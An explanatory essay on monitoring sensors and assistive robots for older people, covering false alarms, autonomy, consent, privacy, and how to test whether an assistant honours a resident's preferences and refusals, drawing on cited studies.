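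*Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* describes a three-month British pilot in which 46 of 61 alerts were false. Participants accepted a few false alarms, but when there were too many, they found them intrusive and trusted the system less.

Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, reviewed 58 studies of alarms that sound when someone gets up from a bed or chair. Frequent false alerts made staff trust the alarms less and respond more slowly. Some care home workers switched alarms off, left dead batteries in place or claimed their pagers were broken. Families, however, often believed that an alarm almost guaranteed there would be no falls.

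An alarm may make the person in the bed feel restricted. In one study in the review, 30 per cent of patients and relatives considered the alarms a restraint, compared with 21 per cent of staff. Some staff also thought the noise agitated people and so contributed to falls. A trial on 18 hospital wards found that heavy use of alarms did not produce significantly fewer falls than reducing or ending their use. Four fifths of the studies in the review took place in hospitals, where people stay for days and expect supervision, so constant alarms might be harder to bear at home.

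### Feeling watched and feeling replaced

Besides causing false alarms, monitoring may reduce older people's sense of autonomy. Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, surveyed 298 people aged 60 and over in the Chinese cities of Hangzhou and Ningbo. All had used or encountered a service such as a health monitor or an emergency call device in the past year. Those who thought that algorithms played a larger part in their care reported feeling less in charge of their daily routines and care.

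Huang estimated how much of the link between algorithmic care and lower autonomy is explained by people feeling that the system is taking over decisions and feeling that it is watching them. People who perceived more algorithmic involvement felt more strongly that the system was deciding for them (0.40), and people with that feeling reported less autonomy (−0.29). The indirect effect through this feeling is roughly the product of those two associations, and Huang estimated it at −0.112 by repeatedly resampling the data. The estimated indirect effect through feeling watched is −0.149, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the survey does not show that feeling watched matters more. Together, the two feelings account for about three quarters of the link.

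The survey cannot show causation because participants answered it only once. People who already feel that others control their lives may be quicker to notice what a machine decides. Huang measured how intensive people thought the technology was, not how many sensors they had or what the sensors did.

A separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. Huang randomly assigned 233 older people to read about one of two care systems. One collected data continuously and used automatic alerts and suggestions to shape the person's care. The other mainly recorded and displayed information, and the person and staff discussed what to do. Autonomy ratings averaged 3.66 for the first and 4.06 for the second on a seven-point scale. Because assignment was random, the description caused the difference, but participants only imagined living with a system. The first description also combined more monitoring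 with less discussion, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

In the survey, digital skills weakened the link between intensive care and the feeling of losing control over decisions, but made no clear difference to the feeling of being watched. Lessons in using the app may therefore help people who feel that the machine decides for them. Someone who feels that "there are always eyes in the house", as one of Huang's interviewees put it, probably needs fewer sensors.

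### Residents and carers in Switzerland

Older people and their carers can disagree about monitoring, and either side may be the one that wants more of it. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) draws on interviews in Switzerland with 27 older people, mostly in their eighties and nineties, and 23 professional carers. Some carers wanted alarms because a resident who fell might lie injured for hours. Some older people thought alarms were unnecessary at their age. One woman in her nineties who lived alone said of a possible fall, "I just fall out". A carer described residents who climbed over the foot of the bed to avoid the pressure mat beside it, which is surely more dangerous than stepping on the mat.

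Other older people wanted more monitoring than carers thought worthwhile. A man who had fallen at home, and got help only because his wife was there, saw the value of an alarm button for when he was alone. Some carers doubted that monitoring very old people with several illnesses was useful, and one carer complained about a resident who pressed her button every few minutes to have her back scratched or some water poured. The resident may have been lonely, and if so, a better sensor would not have helped her or the carer.

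Tian and colleagues recommend that carers and older people discuss their views on ageing, risk and death before choosing devices. They would still require carers to offer a minimum level of care, even when both consider emergency alerts pointless. That requirement is sensible because someone who has refused resuscitation may still want help getting off the floor with a broken hip, although the paper suggests that fall alerts may not serve that person's wishes.

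The researchers did not interview residents together with their own carers, and participants saw only pictures or videos of the devices. The interviews therefore show which disagreements arise, but not how often they occur between residents and their carers.

### Choices to make before switching it on

Home monitoring should use the least revealing sensor that can detect the event the person is worried about. If she fears lying on the floor unnoticed, a pendant or motion sensor may be enough, and a camera would reveal far more than anyone needs. There are also intermediate options. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) concerns microphones for assisted living that detect activities from sound after software has removed the speech.

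Bathrooms and bedrooms are the most private rooms, but many falls happen there. Leaving a room without sensors protects privacy but loses some accuracy. *An Approach for Representing Sensor Data to Validate Alerts* describes a woman who was asleep when a relative came in late and went to his own bedroom, which had no sensors. The last movement the system detected was in the hall, so it raised an alarm about prolonged inactivity there. Protecting the relative's privacy was probably worth an occasional false alarm like this.

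**Who sees the data.** As with fall alerts, the person who lives with the sensors should choose who receives the data, and she needs to know who else has access. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2026) found that five older users of voice devices did not know who could see their data, and judged their understanding too limited for proper consent. Designers may hear more from the people who receive the data than from the people being monitored. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of sensor data for distant families, drew on interviews with 12 relatives but only two older people. The researchers stopped recruiting older people early because they thought participants would need to live with the system to form useful opinions about privacy.

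When Fritz and colleagues' system raised an alert, it contacted the participant first, then a friend or relative, then a health worker. This order lets participants explain before anyone worries, but only if they answer. One participant wanted the messages to her supporter to stop, saying, "I don't want to alarm her!" A possible fall needs a faster response than a late bedtime. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that starts a 60-second check when someone appears to be lying down or has closed eyes. The person can end the check by saying "okay" or pressing a button, and the robot does not ask again during the same rest. But someone sound asleep may miss the check, and the robot would then treat a nap as an emergency.

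*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) treats the ability to refuse, pause or mute a device as part of privacy, and recommends settings that people can see and reverse. A woman might pause her home sensors for an evening when a friend visits, and set them to restart at midnight in case she forgets to turn them back on. If pausing them sends her son a message, he will know she is doing something she wanted to keep private.

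Few people can judge monitoring before they have tried it. A good time to ask an older person again for her consent is after the first two or three weeks, when the provider can show her the record of her days and who has looked at it. The provider should also ask before adding a sensor, sharing the data with someone new or using it for a new purpose, and whenever her health or ability to decide changes. If she doesn't reply, the provider should ask in person instead of treating silence as renewed consent.

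### When refusing means moving

The strongest argument for monitoring is that it could let someone stay at home who would otherwise have to move. Many people would readily accept a few sensors to keep their own kitchen, neighbours and front door. Monitoring may then increase their autonomy overall, even if they dislike being watched.

Evidence that home monitoring delays moving out of the home is weak. In *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies' Influence on Home Care Clients' Ability to Stay Home*, Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 313 pairs of Canadian home care clients and caregivers. About a third of the pairs received monitoring fitted to their needs, in addition to ordinary home care. Over a year, the rate at which clients became unable to return home was 30 per cent lower with monitoring in Ontario and 10 per cent higher in Nova Scotia. Neither difference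 was statistically significant. In Ontario, the plausible results ranged from a 70 per cent reduction to a 40 per cent increase, so the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit or some harm.

A larger study in Toronto looks more encouraging. Salahub, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *Days at Home for Older Adults Receiving a Remote Monitoring Intervention*, compared 1,494 people in a monitoring programme with 1,494 similar people who received home care. Over 100 days, the monitored group spent 3.4 more days at home, mainly because they survived longer. But the study was not randomised, and such an early difference in survival may mean that the monitored group was healthier to begin with. Neither study therefore supports promising a parent that sensors will keep them out of a care home.

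Suppose a woman who has fallen twice must choose between sensors in every room and a care home, and she chooses the sensors. Her consent can still be valid, since people often make real decisions between options they dislike. If living alone would not be reasonably safe without monitoring, the pressure to accept it comes mostly from her condition. If her provider could send someone each evening but offers only sensors because they are cheaper, the provider has created much of the pressure, and her consent is not fully free.

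Funding can encourage the use of remote monitoring in place of in-person help. Berridge, in *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring*, notes that the technology is meant partly to reduce reliance on such help. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers the monitoring, and its clients are among those least able to pay for an evening visit themselves.

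Consent is also not fully free if withdrawing it later would mean losing her home, or if relatives threaten her with a care home whenever she unplugs a sensor. Before asking her, the provider should write down what will happen if she says no, including any alternative it could reasonably offer, such as a pendant, a daily phone call or fewer sensors. If the only alternative is moving, the provider should record that she accepted monitoring to stay at home. Otherwise, the next person to read her file may conclude that she likes being monitored and add a camera.

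## Testing whether preferences have been understood

Each setting in an assistant configured for one person is a guess about what that person wants. A provider can check these guesses by trying the system out with the person before installing it in their home, and by watching how they use it afterwards. The provider needs several measures, because any one of them can look good while the system serves the person badly.

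| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stated choices | How often the system picks what she picked | She may choose differently another day, or like several options equally |
| Corrections and overrides | How often she changes or stops what it does | She may have given up, or be unable to reach the control |
| Refusals honoured | How often it stops after a "no" | Its log leaves out every "no" it failed to hear |
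| Sense of agency | How strong she says it is after using the system | The feeling can be strong just because the system guessed right |
| Satisfaction | How much she says she likes it | She may be polite, or enjoying the novelty |
| Abandonment | Whether she stops using it | She may keep it for lack of anything better, or stop because she has recovered |

### Reading the measures

A fair test of agreement checks the assistant's predictions against choices it has not been given. If a woman has made 20 choices about breakfast, staff can set up the assistant with 15 of them and see whether it predicts the other five. They should compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule. If she has tea on four mornings out of five, a system that always predicts tea will be right 80 per cent of the time.

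Low agreement can also be harmless. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that decides when to bring the next bite. The diner wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor, which pick up head movements, chewing and talking. A program uses these signals to predict how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot moves forward if the prediction is below a set limit and otherwise stops. Raising the limit makes the robot more assertive.

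The researchers compared the program's commands with those of six people who had moved and stopped the robot by pressing a button. Even with the best limit for each person, the program gave the same command only 70 per cent of the time. Yet when 15 other people ate alone with the system, all called its timing appropriate. Diners will accept many timings, and the same person may call the robot forward while still chewing at one bite and wait at the next.

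An assistant's log leaves out any refusal the assistant fails to recognise. If a resident says "no" ten times, and the assistant recognises six of these and stops each time, the log will show that it honoured every refusal, though it missed four. Somebody has to sit in the room for an hour, count the refusals and compare their count with the log.

Two disabled people who later ate with the *WAFFLE* system at home gave it the top score for feeling in control when they dined alone, although a program chose when to offer each bite. One said, "I'm in control of the meal". The robot mostly came when they wanted it, so the scores are little evidence of how they would feel when it guessed wrong. A tester could find out by asking a diner to turn down a bite just as the robot is bringing it.

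Satisfaction scores tend to be high from the start. *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness*, a review of research on social robots for older adults, found that 16 of 17 studies judged the robots acceptable, but in three of them enjoyment or perceived agency fell over time. *Robots in Senior-Living Facilities* (Trainum, Hauser and Xie, 2022) reviewed 78 articles and found that few had controlled for novelty. A score from the first week is therefore of little use until someone asks again in the third month.

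### When nobody presses the button

Suppose an assistant dims a resident's lights at nine every evening, and she has overridden it once in a month. The log would look the same in at least three cases. She may like the dark at nine. She may have turned the lights back up on the first night, seen them dim again on the second, and decided that complaining was useless. Or she may find the control hard to reach because it is an app on a phone that charges across the room.

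Staff can check the control by asking her to turn the lights up while they watch without helping. If she can do it easily, they can look at when the override happened. An early attempt that changed nothing, followed by silence, suggests that she gave up. The most informative test is to reverse the default for a few days, with her agreement, so that the lights stay on until she asks for the dark. The original setting was right if she asks at nine, and wrong if she reads until eleven, even though she had not objected for a month. Reversing the default also deals with the problem in the Carnegie Mellon study, where the dial always started in the middle.

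Overrides should also be measured as a share of the assistant's actions. Two corrections a week is a rate of 20% for an assistant that acts ten times a week, but only 1% for one that acts 200 times.

### The same robot, alone and in company

A system can pass a careful test and still fail in a different setting. Padmanabha and colleagues had their 15 diners try three ways of timing a bite, first alone and then while talking to a researcher, or the other way round. The table shows how many diners called the timing appropriate.

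| What triggers the bite | Alone | In company |
|---|---|---|
| A timer, every 45 seconds | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The diner opens their mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| The wearable sensors | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

To use the mouth trigger, a diner had to turn towards the robot's camera and open their mouth wide, which was easy when eating alone but awkward in the middle of telling a story. The timer's 45-second wait was too long for people eating alone, but less of a problem during conversation. A provider who tested only at solitary meals would have found unanimous approval for the mouth trigger and might have rejected the timer.

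With so few diners, chance could explain some of this. Four people changed their minds about the mouth trigger, all in the same direction. If company made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The diners' other ratings make company a more convincing explanation, since when eating with others they found the mouth trigger significantly more distracting than the sensors and worse for conversation.

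The wording of the question also mattered. When the same people rated the timer on a scale from "very early" to "very late", nobody eating alone chose "right time", although eight of them had just called it appropriate. A resident who is asked only whether a setting is "all right" may say yes even if she would like to change it.

The two disabled diners could adjust how assertive the robot was on a scale from 1 to 5. One chose 1, the other chose 5, and both enjoyed their meals. The 15 diners without disabilities had all used a fixed level of 3. A home trial should cover each situation in which the person will use the device, including a meal with visitors and an evening when she is tired, and the software should store her answers for each situation separately.

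### How many trials are enough

A provider usually watches a system work a few times before accepting it. Suppose an assistant stops after each of ten refusals. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)^10. At 95 per cent confidence, ten clean trials rule out only those failure rates that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

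(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The assistant could therefore be ignoring about one refusal in four. Thirty trials without a failure lower the upper limit on that rate to about 10 per cent, and a hundred lower it to about 3 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If one failure occurs, the number rises to 473.

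Treating the trials as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose ten residents each refuse something 30 times and the assistant stops every time. That gives 300 trials without a failure, but from only ten people. If the assistant fails mainly with certain voices, the result is still compatible with up to 26 per cent of residents having such a voice.

Testers should not ask a frail resident to say "no" 299 times, so the developer can run the large test on recordings of many older speakers, including people with slurred or quiet speech, and publish the result. Ten trials with the resident will then catch a gross failure, and staff can keep counting failures after installation. The amount of proof needed depends on the harm a failure could cause. A badly timed spoonful is a nuisance, but a robot that keeps pushing after a refusal could hurt someone, so it also needs a stop button that works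 without the software.

### Who takes part in the studies

Results from other people can fill part of the gap if those people resemble the resident. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) reviewed 87 papers on robots that physically help disabled people, and half of the papers had no disabled participants. Nearly all the early studies of what to build included disabled people, but most evaluations of the resulting robots did not. Some researchers simulated disability with blindfolds or braces. Padmanabha and colleagues strapped their 15 diners, aged 19 to 28, into a wheelchair. Straps restrict movement but don't reproduce difficulty swallowing or the experience of being fed for ten years.

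The reasons are mostly practical. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports that disabled people have less access to transport and to the technology researchers use to recruit, and that barriers to higher education keep many of them out of the student population that studies often rely on. In the three projects the paper describes, the disabled people who worked with the researchers throughout were all technology enthusiasts. They can report what a robot is like after the novelty has worn off, but they may tolerate faults that would make a less keen user give up.

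Those researchers also learned from long partnerships that the strength of a person's voice varies from day to day, which affects speech recognition. Two participants in a survey by Fischer-Janzen and colleagues likewise said that their limitations changed daily. Because abilities can vary in this way, testing on only one good day is unreliable.

Older people with cognitive impairment take part even less often. Samuel et al. (2023) reviewed 60 publications on robots that help older people with daily activities and found that most were pilot studies whose participants had no identified cognitive impairment. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of research on how people interact with robots, found that only 18.1 per cent of studies reported whether participants had a disability.

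*Older adults' participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology* (Dharmansyah, Rahayuwati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of older people's part in designing these products. Older people mostly described their needs at the beginning or tried a product at the end, and were less involved in proposing ideas and building prototypes. They clearly shared design decisions throughout in only three studies. In most of the others, designers consulted them but made the decisions themselves. People with cognitive impairment mainly evaluated finished ideas or took part through someone else, even when the product was for them. The search covered only work in English and may have missed engineering conferences, so there are probably more examples of shared design.

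Findings from younger disabled adults vary in how well they apply to older people. The finding that a mouth trigger interrupts conversation should hold at any age, because it follows from how people talk and eat. Findings that depend on memory, reading, learning a control or explaining one's wishes apply much less well, so the FEAST and Pittsburgh results are a poor guide to people with dementia.

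The *WAFFLE* program learned from 14 people with an average age of 26, so it may misread people with different physical conditions. Large head movements make the robot pause, so a woman with a head tremor might wait a long time for her food. A man who stops chewing because he is struggling to swallow might appear ready for more. Nobody has tested either case, and a care home should test both with a therapist present before leaving such a resident alone with the robot.

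A local test is still needed even when larger trials exist. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots, some with older people and some with children, and pooled results for seven outcomes, including depression and agitation. The average effect favoured the robots for every outcome, but the range of effects expected in a new setting always included zero.

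### What abandonment figures are worth

Dharmansyah and colleagues write that people commonly abandon or never use around 30 per cent of assistive devices. They cite a market report and a design study of smart homes for people with dementia for this figure, rather than calculating it from their 15 studies. *From abandonment to adoption*, a 2026 article on technology for people with little or no sight, gives a similar figure of about 29 per cent, but traces it to research from the 1980s and 1990s and calls the evidence limited and outdated. It also cites rates as high as 78 per cent for hearing aids. A family cannot use a general figure to estimate how likely a grandmother is to give up a talking robot.

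The definition of abandonment also causes problems. *From abandonment to adoption* counts replacing a device with a different type as abandonment, so a man who moves from a walking frame to a wheelchair has abandoned the frame, though it may have served him well for years. *Minor Resistance* describes a model that explains abandonment as a mismatch between the person and the wider setting where they use the device. On that view, a woman might stop wearing a working alarm pendant because her friends at cards ask about it.

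A provider should ask everyone who stops using the robot why they stopped, and record the answer in their own words. It should also ask people who still use the robot whether they would want it back if it were gone.

### When the system's own figures improve

Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, argue that a robot which anticipates a person's needs and spares them effort can erode their autonomy while scoring well on engagement, compliance and efficiency. For example, a robot might detect that a man is dressing slowly one week and start laying out his clothes. He puts them on, the robot counts this as approval, and its confidence in the prediction increases. After six months he dresses faster and corrects nothing, but he no longer chooses his shirts.

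A robot's wrong model of a person can seem to be confirmed in the same way, because people adapt to how the robot treats them. If it offers someone only easy puzzles, it will collect only evidence that they do easy puzzles. Andriella and colleagues suggest that robots should occasionally try something else, recheck old conclusions, and gradually discount outdated ones. They add that surprises distress some people, so changes may need to be gradual and agreed beforehand. They also want researchers to measure autonomy, confidence and retained skills over months, since a robot cannot detect this kind of failure from its own scores.

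The paper draws on workshops, expert debates and earlier research, and does not measure how often any of this happens. Losing a skill is not always harmful. A woman who has long hated fastening buttons may be delighted to stop. With her consent, a carer can pause the robot's help for a morning to see whether she can still do the task and whether she wants to. The pause also shows how she would manage if the robot broke down, which is a concern when people become attached to a robot. Andriella and colleagues cite a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal.

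### When to ask again

A person's preferences can change within a few months. Some events make a change likely enough that the provider should ask again without waiting for a complaint.

| Event | What may have changed | What to ask or test |
|---|---|---|
| A fall | Her confidence as well as her strength, and what her relatives want | Which tasks she wants more help with, asked of her before her family |
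| A hospital stay | Her strength, medicines and daily routine | Which settings are only for her recovery, and when they should end |
| A new diagnosis | What she can do now, and what she expects to lose | What matters most to her, before anyone loads standard settings for the condition |
| A change of carer | Who sees her data, and who knows the habits nobody wrote down | Who may change settings, with the new carer listening to her answers |
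| A software update | The voice, menus, speech recognition or default settings | Whether her saved settings survived, and whether she can still stop the system |

Updates are easy to overlook because nothing about the person has changed. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, some people said they had given up a technology partly because updates made it harder to use. If an update changes how a system recognises "no", the earlier trials of refusals are out of date and the count has to start again.

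If none of these events occurs, a review a few weeks after installation and then about every three months is reasonable. Each review can be short. Staff might ask about the three or four settings that most affect her day, in the same words as before, and watch her use the stop control once.

Answers given just after a shock may not last. If a woman asks for a bathroom alert the day after a fall, staff should switch it on that evening, record that she asked for it because of the fall, and agree on a date to ask whether she still wants it.
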